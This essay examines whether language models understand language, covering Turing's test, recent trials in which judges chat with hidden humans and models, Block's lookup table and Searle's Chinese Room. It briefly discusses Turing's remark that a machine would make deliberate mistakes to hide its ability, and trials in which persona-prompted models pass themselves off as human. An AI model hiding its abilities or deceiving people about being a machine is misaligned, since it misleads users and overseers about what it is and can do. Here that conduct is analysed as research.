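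The learner can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that check whether a written number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. If *M* is infinite, the check always gives "true". The learner has to stop asking eventually. Suppose the largest *n* it asked about was 1,000, and the check gave "true" every time. It would have received the same answers if *M* were 1,001, but then the check gives "false" for 1,001 and every larger number. Since the learner can't tell these two cases apart, it must be wrong in one of them.

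The proof is valid, but it is not clear that the learner fails because it has only text. An engineer who could run the program but not look up *M* would have the same difficulty after any finite number of trials. If *n* has an upper limit, a small number of questions is enough. The difficulty comes from using finite evidence to decide among infinitely many possibilities, which people also have to do when they learn a language. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about English, although they expect natural languages to be harder because what "that" refers to can depend on things outside the text.

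A more hopeful result concerns entailment, the relation between two sentences when the first cannot be true without the second. After "I have two cats", people rarely say "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant, but they might well say "One is orange". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if speakers always tried to be informative and brief, one could work out which sentences entail which from a model that assigned every text its exact probability. Roughly, the test is whether sentence *y* is as likely after sentence *x* as it is after *y* itself, because if *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* is as redundant as saying *y* twice.

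*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this test to real language models. The scores distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance, but on most of the datasets they did so in the wrong direction, because entailed sentences were *more* likely than the theory predicted. People often repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples from books, news and websites, 0.2 to 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the sentences before them, whereas the researchers expected fewer than one in 10,000 from speakers who avoid redundancy. So the probabilities carry information about entailment, but the researchers needed examples that people had already labelled to find out which way to read the scores, much as the reader of the two-sentence text needs someone to tell her which side is left.

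Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a limit on what anyone can recover about a speaker's intended meaning from her words alone. If *M* is the meaning she intends, *U* her utterance and *C* the context, then

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side measures how uncertain the meaning is for someone who has only the words. The right side divides this uncertainty into the part that remains in context and the part that the context removes. Mandarin speakers, for example, can leave out "you" when they ask "Do you have chewing gum?" If the words fit "you" and "she" equally well, no amount of training will let a listener without the context guess correctly more than half the time.

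Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked a pronoun. They calculated that the line alone is enough to identify the intended pronoun in at most about 93 per cent of cases. A rule that gave the pronoun if the line had one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85 per cent of the time. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better, including three also trained on images.

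This limit applies to people too. A Mandarin speaker who found one of these lines on a slip of paper could not be sure whom it was about either, but we would not conclude that she didn't understand Mandarin. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context. A chatbot receives that conversation as text, so the limit for an isolated line does not apply to its replies in a long conversation.

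## Conversation as a test of understanding

A speaker can check whether someone has understood her by asking a question and judging the answer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines the same way.

### Turing's game and the oral examination

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He thought it would be absurd to define them by common usage, because an opinion poll could then settle the question. He asked instead how well a machine could play a game he called the imitation game. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go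 wrong as often as before. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not propose this figure as a pass mark. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes, because always adding correctly would give it away. A player can therefore do better in the game by hiding an ability.

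Turing discussed understanding in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already play the imitation game, without the second player, in oral examinations to find out whether a candidate "really understands something" or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

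Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, surely wouldn't mind that comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

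Each of the examiner's questions depends on the answer before it. When the machine objects to the rhythm of "a spring day", he offers a phrase with the right rhythm. When it objects that winter days are unpleasant, he brings up a pleasant one, Christmas. A pupil who had memorised a commentary on the poem might be able to answer the question about spring, but would need a lot of luck to answer the one about Christmas. Turing thought that if a machine kept answering this well, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to cover devices like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and it also fits the toy parrot with a recorder inside.

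The oral examination tests whether the candidate understands sonnets, while the imitation game tests whether the candidate can convince a judge that it is human. A machine that said at the start that it was a machine would lose the imitation game but could still do brilliantly in the examination. A person who typed "no idea, i hated poetry at school" might well convince a judge that he was human with an answer that would fail the examination.

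### Three ways to read a pass

Defining understanding as the ability to get through a long and demanding conversation has problems, even though it would settle whether a machine that did so understood. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* comes close to this definition when it says that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". A woman who has never learned to read or type could fail a typed test and still follow every word of a radio play. The definition also makes understanding depend on the judge. A machine could convince a tired judge and then fail to convince a sharp one without any change in what it understands. Evidence from outside a conversation can also show that a claim of understanding is false. An examiner who finds the answers written on a candidate's sleeve has learned something relevant without asking another question.

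Alternatively, passing could be a *sufficient condition* for understanding. Anything that passes would then understand, but so might things that don't pass, such as the radio listener. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, reads Turing as holding that the right behaviour is enough to settle whether a machine is intelligent. This fits a passage in which Turing admits that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail, but says that this need not trouble us if a machine succeeds. However, he also calls the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, therefore thinks Turing would say only that such a machine passes the test, not that it thinks. Turing's paper may not contain an exact doctrine, since his friend Robin Gandy said he meant it as propaganda more than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

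Whatever Turing meant, a single possible system that passes his test without understanding is enough to refute the claim that passing is sufficient for understanding. The philosopher Ned Block described one that looks up its replies in an enormous table.

The third option is to treat a pass as *defeasible evidence*, which supports a conclusion but can lose its force when we learn more. A signature is good evidence that the owner of an account signed a cheque, even though forgers exist. Examiners pass a candidate who answers well in an oral examination, but withdraw the pass if they discover that someone was giving him the answers through an earpiece. On this reading, Block's table shows that a pass could mislead us, but not that passes usually do.

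### Explaining good answers

When an examiner concludes that a candidate understands, she is choosing the best explanation of his answers. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Here it goes roughly as follows:

1. The candidate gave suitable answers to a long series of questions that he could not have foreseen.
2. If he understands the subject, that would explain his answers.
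3. The other explanations that anyone can think of fit the answers less well.
4. So he probably understands the subject.

The third step is the hard one. A standard rule of probability shows how much depends on it:

odds of understanding after the answers = odds before × P(answers | he understands) / P(answers | he doesn't).

Suppose the examiner initially thinks a pupil is equally likely to understand the sonnet or to have learnt some notes by heart. Suppose also that nine in ten pupils who understand it can answer the question about Christmas, but only one in ten of the rote learners can. A good answer then makes understanding nine times as likely as rote learning. But if a copy of the examiner's questions has gone round the school, and nine in ten of the rote learners can now answer too, a good answer leaves the two equally likely.

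Memorisation is the first alternative to understanding that an examiner has to rule out, especially with a language model. People have reprinted and discussed Turing's exchange about the sonnet for more than 75 years, so a model that gave the same answers might only be repeating them. An examiner today would do better to ask about "Shall I compare thee to a parking fine?" The line scans, so a candidate who objects to it has to find some other fault, and the reason probably isn't in any commentary.

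Asking new questions doesn't rule out imitation, because a candidate can compose new sentences that merely sound like good answers. A student who has picked up how critics write can say of almost any poem that its imagery "unsettles the speaker's confidence". To catch him, the examiner needs questions whose plausible-sounding answers are wrong. For example, if he has noticed that proposed changes to famous lines usually spoil the rhythm, he may say that "a summer's night" wouldn't scan, although it does. But the more of these questions a candidate gets right, the less imitation explains his answers. Someone who is always right about which phrases scan must be keeping track of syllables and stresses somehow, and anyone who still calls this imitation has to say what the candidate is missing.

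The examiner might also be reading too much into the answers. Rapaport describes a conversation between a user pretending to be Hamlet and ELIZA, a 1966 program that finds patterns in what people type and responds with stock phrases or pieces of their own sentences. ELIZA repeated an earlier remark, which happened to fit so well with what had just come up that the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the insight was the user's own. One way to check for this is to give a program like ELIZA the same test.

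Konigsberg thinks the inference is much better supported for people than for machines. When a woman says she is in pain, we know she has a nervous system, a body that can be injured, and a childhood in which she learned what pain is. With a machine, Konigsberg says, behaviour is the only evidence. That is a little too strong, because we also know something about how developers build and train language models. But this knowledge gives us particular reasons to worry about memorised text and imitation, reasons we rarely have with a stranger.

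According to Konigsberg, AI researchers have ignored this difference. They give a system a set of questions labelled "reasoning" or "understanding" and take a high score to show that the system reasons or understands. The psychologist Edwin Boring said in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and Konigsberg thinks the field now takes this for granted. Konigsberg recommends the methods that psychologists adopted when they gave up behaviourism, the policy of studying only observable behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Right and wrong answers alone would not have revealed that people took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were turning the object round in their minds.

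The example is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Konigsberg draws. Response time is also behaviour. Shepard and Metzler learned about a hidden process by measuring behaviour more carefully and varying the questions systematically, as Turing's examiner does. Their work shows that a score alone reveals little about how someone reached the answers, but it doesn't show that behaviour can never reveal this.

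### What happened when people played

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent trial at the University of California San Diego and reported it in 2025. They used the three-party format, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. After five minutes the judge had to choose the human, so a machine that judges could not tell from a person would be chosen half the time. The judges were students and people recruited online.

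The researchers gave some of the models a long prompt that told them to play a particular character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models learned only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. These are the percentages of games in which the judge chose the machine:

| System | With a persona | Without a persona |
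|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21 |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23 |

GPT-4.5 with a persona did significantly better than the people it played against. If the test measured understanding of English, this would mean that GPT-4.5 understood it better than those people did, but the conversations give us no reason to believe that. ELIZA's result is also hard to explain as a measure of understanding. It did about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can summarise a contract and ELIZA can't even identify what one is about. Perhaps some judges expected a machine to be helpful and took ELIZA's evasive replies for those of a bored human.

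A judge who says "human" is reporting that one participant's messages seemed more like a person's than the other's did. This depends on what the judge expects people and machines to sound like, and on how the person at the other keyboard happened to write. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, judges accepted real people as human only 66 per cent of the time. The best prompt for GPT-4 scored 49.7 per cent, according to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*

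This also explains why the persona made such a difference. Developers train chatbots to be polite, thorough and well organised, and people chatting with a stranger for five minutes are usually none of these. When a page of instructions told GPT-4.5 to write differently, the judges chose it twice as often. The instructions changed none of the numbers that training had set inside the model, so they are unlikely to have doubled its understanding of English.

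Following the directions is some evidence of understanding, since the model arguably has to work out from a short description how such a person would answer a question about the weekend. But an examiner could test this openly, by asking the model to write like an introverted student and then like a retired judge, without deceiving anyone about who was writing. Jones himself calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

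A much larger trial used a simpler design. In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with one partner, either another player or a language model with a persona. They identified 68 per cent of their partners correctly. VentureBeat's *One third of people can't tell a human from an AI* reports that they were right 73 per cent of the time about humans and 60 per cent about bots. The headline understates how many players couldn't tell, because those players would still be right half the time by guessing. If some players could always tell and the rest guessed at random, 68 per cent correct would mean that only 36 per cent could tell.

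Two minutes is too short for a serious examination. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave judges as much time as they wanted, and the games took between 30 and 100 minutes. They used Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a language model because it is rarer in training text and its spoken form differs greatly from its written form. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both replies side by side, and guessed which was human after each round and again at the end. To keep their own ideas out of the persona, the researchers gave the model the same description of the game as the players and had it write its own prompt. They added only that its replies should be about as long as the human's.

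At the end of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored the result by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was (17 − 16) / 36, or about 0.03. They had predicted that the judges would beat chance, and concluded that the model had passed. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

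The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. Half the judges started by looking at language, and often took slang or colloquial grammar as a sign of a human. One judge pointed to a missing comma and a word form that translates roughly as "gonna". Across all 178 rounds, verdicts based on language scored −0.35, clearly worse than guessing. Verdicts based on memories, feelings or tastes scored 0.14, and those based on the known habits and weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. But a judge who identifies a machine by a known habit hasn't learned that it misunderstood her question.

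Segersven and Henttonen say the test shows whether a player can pass as a member of a particular community, which depends on how well the judges know that community as well as on the player. They don't treat it as a measure of intelligence. In an earlier trial with rock climbers, a language model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Passing as a climber takes real competence with the way climbers talk, and Segersven and Henttonen are right that critics who call it surface mimicry underrate that competence. But someone who had never climbed might also pass after years of listening to climbers in a café.

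Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder by asking machines to imitate one particular person. A judge who knows that person chats with him and with an impersonator, and has up to ten minutes to tell them apart. Their machine was a language model with access to ten years of one researcher's private messages. When his friends competed with the machine at imitating him, the judges, who were also friends or colleagues, chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When he played against it, they chose him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance. The players also had to stick to a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game too easy.

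The friends who lost to the machine in this game were fluent in English and knew the researcher personally, but they lost because they couldn't imitate his writing as well as the machine did. A better imitation doesn't show a better understanding of the language, even when the judges are the people most likely to spot an imitation.

### Credulous and incredulous judges

Rapaport argues that there isn't a single Turing test, because so much depends on the judge. Credulous judges, as he calls them, have a friendly conversation, notice nothing odd, and treat the other party as intelligent. Anyone who accepts the AI-written answer at the top of a search results page is unknowingly judging this way. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for weaknesses and compare the answers with those of an ideally intelligent person. In Rapaport's view, language models have clearly passed with credulous judges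 but generally failed with incredulous ones.

The distinction is useful, but Rapaport partly defines the judges by their verdicts. His credulous judge doesn't tell the machine from a person, while his incredulous judge can. An expert's verdict is informative only if we choose the expert and agree on what counts as a failure before the conversation starts. Otherwise a determined critic could reject any machine, much as Trott's axiomatic rejecters do. Rapaport's list of what an expert should look for has 18 entries, including planning and the other abilities he had required in 2000. He wrote in January 2026 that models lacked many of these abilities, but warned that the list might already be out of date. By the end of the year, agents built on language models were routinely carrying out long plans.

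Turing's oral examination relies on asking candidates for reasons, but Rapaport worries that the reasons a machine gives may not explain its answers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in translating a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the actual explanation and not just more text that sounded likely. Fortnow conceded that he could hope for no more than a simplified picture of the model's reasoning.

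People also invent reasons for what they have done, as Rapaport says, and some split-brain patients do so confidently. This worry matters most if we want to know how a system works, and less if we want to know whether the candidate understands the sonnet. A poet may have written "summer's day" without thinking about rhythm, and noticed that "spring day" wouldn't scan only when the examiner asked. His answer shows that he knows something about why the line works, though it doesn't explain how he came to write it.

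### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has recently applied similar reasoning to people by requiring a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now use AI tools to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and the organisers feared talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

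A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be excellent evidence that its author understood it, because hardly anyone could write one without understanding it. AI has made authors who don't understand their work much more likely to produce a good paper. By the rule for odds, a good paper is now weaker evidence that its author understands it, although the proof is no less correct.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. At least one author must appear in the video and give the talk personally, although authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and mainly judge the paper, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

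This is a weaker test than Turing's, because nobody asks the author anything. He could memorise a script, which an oral examination should detect. But a live examination would have been a lot of work. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members. The video also tests a person, and reviewers know roughly how hard it is for a person to talk sensibly about a proof for half an hour without following it, but have much less idea how hard that is for a language model.

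### Fluency and experience

In June 2026 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The Atlantic* that fluent text is no reason to think a language model is conscious. According to Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, he pointed out that a model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and nobody thinks this creates two conscious men. If we instead ask it for a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot, and a real person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still only a character.

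*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* replies that fluent speech at least suggests consciousness. If we met aliens with silicon brains and they began talking to us, we should think it more likely that they were conscious. It concedes that speech is weaker evidence in machines built specifically to talk. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* agrees with Chiang that language models aren't conscious, but denies that his comparison with fictional characters proves it.

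Comparing a chatbot to a fictional character gives more reason to doubt that it has experiences than to doubt that it understands. A novelist can write a convincing scene about a grieving widow without feeling any grief at the time. But if the widow is a mathematician who finds the mistake in a colleague's proof, the novelist has to find the mistake himself or get it from someone who can. Similarly, a chatbot that says it is sad may be speaking only as a character, but when it finds a mistake in a proof that nobody has seen before, calling it a character doesn't explain how it did so.

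## The lookup table and the Chinese Room

Two thought experiments describe processes that produce suitable answers but seem to involve no understanding. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a list. John Searle imagined himself working out replies in a language he can't read.

### A stored reply for every conversation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute the view that intelligence is the ability to converse sensibly. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people, and his argument applies equally to understanding. He first made the view as strong as he could. Judges in a Turing test can be gullible or prejudiced, so he replaced them with a requirement that the replies be sensible, and granted that somebody could define "sensible" without mentioning minds. He also required only the *capacity*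 to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say, which a paralysed woman or a clever man pretending to be stupid still has.

Block then described a machine that has the capacity but, he thought, no intelligence. Consider every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. There are only finitely many, because English has finitely many words and an hour leaves time for only so many of them. A large and clever team goes through them all and keeps those in which the second party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then repeats four steps:

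1. Take all the sentences typed so far, in order.
2. Find every stored conversation that begins with exactly those sentences.
3. Pick one of these conversations at random and type its next sentence.
4. Wait for the judge to type another sentence, then return to step 1.

If the judge opens with "What is a kettle?", the machine might pick a conversation in which Aunt Bertha answers that hers whistles. If the judge then asks whether it whistles in tune, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It only compares and copies strings of letters. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

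The machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the team finished its work, such as this morning's news. Block replies that ignorance of the news isn't stupidity, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has been away for 25 years.

### How big the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 possibilities for each word in a conversation. The number of strings of 500 words is therefore

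10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shorter conversations and smaller vocabularies don't help much:

| Vocabulary | Length in words | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| 850 | 500 | about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

The 850 words are the vocabulary of Basic English, a simplified form of English that Block suggested using to make the machine smaller.

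Most of these strings are gibberish, and the team would throw many of them away, but the judge may type gibberish, so the machine needs sensible replies to it. Block also describes a smaller version, which stores one reply to each thing the judge might have said so far. If the judge types 250 of the 500 words, this version still needs about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ replies. Block's own figure for an hour's conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of the number of grammatical 20-word sentences, guessed how many of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour.

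Block didn't think the machine's size mattered, because his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If understanding were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without understanding, even in a universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes could fit inside a head.

The mere possibility of Block's machine doesn't weaken good conversation as evidence of understanding, though. A judge who has spent an hour talking about whatever came to mind can dismiss the lookup table as an explanation, because nobody could have built it. Under the rule for odds, the table would make good answers certain, but the odds that the judge is talking to one are practically zero before the conversation starts.

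Block mentions in passing a smaller machine that is a greater threat than the full lookup table to the evidence from fluent use. People in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a small stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Unlike the full table, it would fit in our universe, and ELIZA alone convinced some of the judges in San Diego that it was human.

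### The people who filled the table

When Block's machine makes a good pun, somebody on the team had already thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man makes brilliant moves without being brilliant himself. A judge who concludes from Aunt Bertha's replies that somebody understood English is therefore correct. The judge's only mistake is to think that the machine understood it during the conversation, when it was the team who understood it while writing the replies.

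One could object that people design every machine, so no machine would have intelligence of its own. Block answers that a machine able to learn and solve problems would be using its own intelligence, just as a woman's intelligence is hers although she owes it partly to her parents. The designers of such a machine wouldn't have thought of its answers in advance.

However, Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it lacks "richness" in the way it processes information, not because its replies are borrowed. In a footnote he supposes that the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident. In that case nobody thought of the pun, but the machine is no cleverer, since it still only matches strings. Block admits that he can't say much about what richness is, but points out that we can know a paper clip isn't alive without having a theory of life.

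### Requiring the machine to be compact

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. This definition rules out the lookup table. Block replied that accepting it also means conceding his main point, because the definition sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

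He didn't think the condition worked, either. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a variant of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also only postpone it. Block also imagined a machine that avoids the explosion but that he still considered unintelligent. It calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type, and it could go on for a year as easily as for an hour. Block says that while you do philosophy, this machine merely calculates particle paths, but he admits that he hasn't argued for this properly. The verdict is much less obvious than it was for the table, because every step of your thinking corresponds to something in the calculation but to nothing in the table.

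Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes compactness exact. Let *N* be the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that nobody could predict from one another, and let *C* be the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Its intelligence density is

*I* = log₂ *N* / *C*.

A table with *N* entries of *b* bits each has *C* = *Nb*, so its density is (log₂ *N*)/(*Nb*), which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. For long multiplication, Choi estimates that the times tables and the rules for carrying take about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6*n*/800, which grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

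Choi's criterion separates a memorised list from a method, but methods meet it too easily. A short program for long multiplication counts as knowing multiplication in Choi's sense, even if it has no information about why anyone would multiply. It resembles the calculator that Rapaport contrasted with a good student. Compactness is plausibly necessary for understanding, but it can't be sufficient.

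Choi's more useful result is about what we can infer from good answers. Someone who speaks Chinese can ask for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. A rulebook with finitely many pages can't list all the answers, so if it always gives the right one, it must contain a method for multiplying. This assumes that questions can be any length, which isn't true in an hour's test. But a table covering an hour's conversation would be far too big to exist, so any real system that converses well for an hour on unforeseen subjects must be using something more general than a list.

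### Searle in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to enthusiasts who said that programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves it out. Schank's programs could give such answers because they stored general information about restaurants.

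Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. The instructions tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story, some questions and information about restaurants, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. In time, to someone outside the room, his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his answers to questions about English stories. But he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

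*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the choice of Chinese as a tendentious example of something unintelligible, since the language has 1.3 billion native speakers. The Chinese Room argument doesn't depend on that choice, because a Chinese speaker who knows no English could follow a rulebook written in Chinese to answer questions in English.

People had told similar stories before Searle. In "The Game", which Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961 under the name Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would see only parts pushing one another. In 1948 Turing described a "paper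 machine", a person who plays chess by following written instructions and doesn't need to know the game. Searle asks readers to imagine themselves in the machine's place, where it seems they can check directly whether they understand anything.

Searle later set out the argument more formally, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms":

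1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have content. When people think, they think about something, such as hamburgers.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Searle concluded only that nothing can understand solely because it runs the right program. He said that machines can obviously think, since our brains are machines and we think. Few critics dispute that minds have content, and programs are formal almost by definition, so most of the dispute is about whether form suffices for content. Searle offers the room as a case in which he has everything a program could give him but understands no Chinese.

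### The man and the system

According to the systems reply, Searle in the room is like one student in the stadium. He doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the system does understand it.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to hold conversations outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger" when he saw it. He concluded that the system couldn't understand Chinese either, because it was just a part of him.

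This doesn't follow, because a part of a person can sometimes do what the person can't. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, but hardly anyone who catches one could solve them. Block and David Cole have compared Searle, once he has memorised the rules, to a case of multiple personality, in which one person in the head understands only English and the other only Chinese.

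Searle's better answer was to ask what reason anyone has to think that the system understands, apart from the fact that its answers are good. Supporters of the systems reply can't assume that good answers are enough, because that is the point in dispute. He added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and that he saw no principled way to say that the Chinese system understands but the stomach doesn't. That comparison is weak, because even if we describe a stomach's activity as information processing, a stomach can't answer a new question about a hamburger.

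*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) sensibly concludes from this exchange that Searle hasn't shown that the system fails to understand, since this doesn't follow from the man's ignorance. But his argument does require anyone who says that the system understands to explain how, when the part that handles the symbols doesn't. The paper also argues that Searle was too generous to computers. The man in the room understands his instructions, wants to learn Chinese, and knows that it is a language whose words refer to things, whereas a processor does none of this.

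### Another mind in the room

Cole thinks the systems reply wrongly attributes understanding to the whole system. Suppose somebody outside the room asks, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast. Suppose the program also answers questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and that one of the Korean answers is "I don't know any Chinese." A single mind can't both know Chinese and not know it. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to minds distinct from both Searle and the whole system. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

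Cole's conclusion has to be conditional, because the two who answer may be only characters, like Ted Chiang's Caesar and Genghis Khan. But Cole does show that if something did understand Chinese, we shouldn't expect it to be Searle.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds such a mind hard to believe in. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with its people doing the calculations, and doubts that a disembodied understanding would appear among them. Cole argues the other way by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons would find it just as hard to believe that together they produce a man who understands English, but they do. The people of India might likewise be wrong to doubt that together they produce a mind that understands.

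### Whose word to take

Zinbiel's blog essay *Searle's Inside Man* gives the room two slots. Questions in Chinese go through the rulebook as before, while questions in English go straight to the man. Someone puts the same question through both slots: do you know what we've been discussing? The Chinese answer is "Of course," but the man writes back in English that he has no idea.

Zinbiel thinks Searle is wrong to treat the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese as evidence about the room. The man sees one tiny step at a time, which Zinbiel compares to reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time. He forms his opinion with his own brain, without using the rulebook, so his report is evidence only about him.

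That is a good reason to set the man's testimony aside. He would see only squiggles whether or not the system understood Chinese, so by the rule for odds his testimony isn't evidence either way. But we can't simply rely on the room's own answer instead. The programmers wrote the rules to produce what a Chinese speaker would say, and a Chinese speaker who was asked "Do you understand Chinese?" would say "Of course." Block's machine would give the same answer if Aunt Bertha spoke Chinese. The answer is one more string from the mapping, and we need to know how the system produced it to judge how strongly it supports the claim that the system understands.

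Searle accepts good answers as evidence of understanding, but thinks further information can defeat that evidence. He considers the objection that we can tell that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, and answers that he is discussing what understanding is, not how we detect it. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that it was running a formal program. He and his critics disagree about whether learning this defeats the evidence from behaviour.

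### Robots and water pipes

The robot reply proposes to give the computer a camera, arms and legs, so that it can connect its symbols to what it sees and touches. Searle remarks that this concedes manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols.

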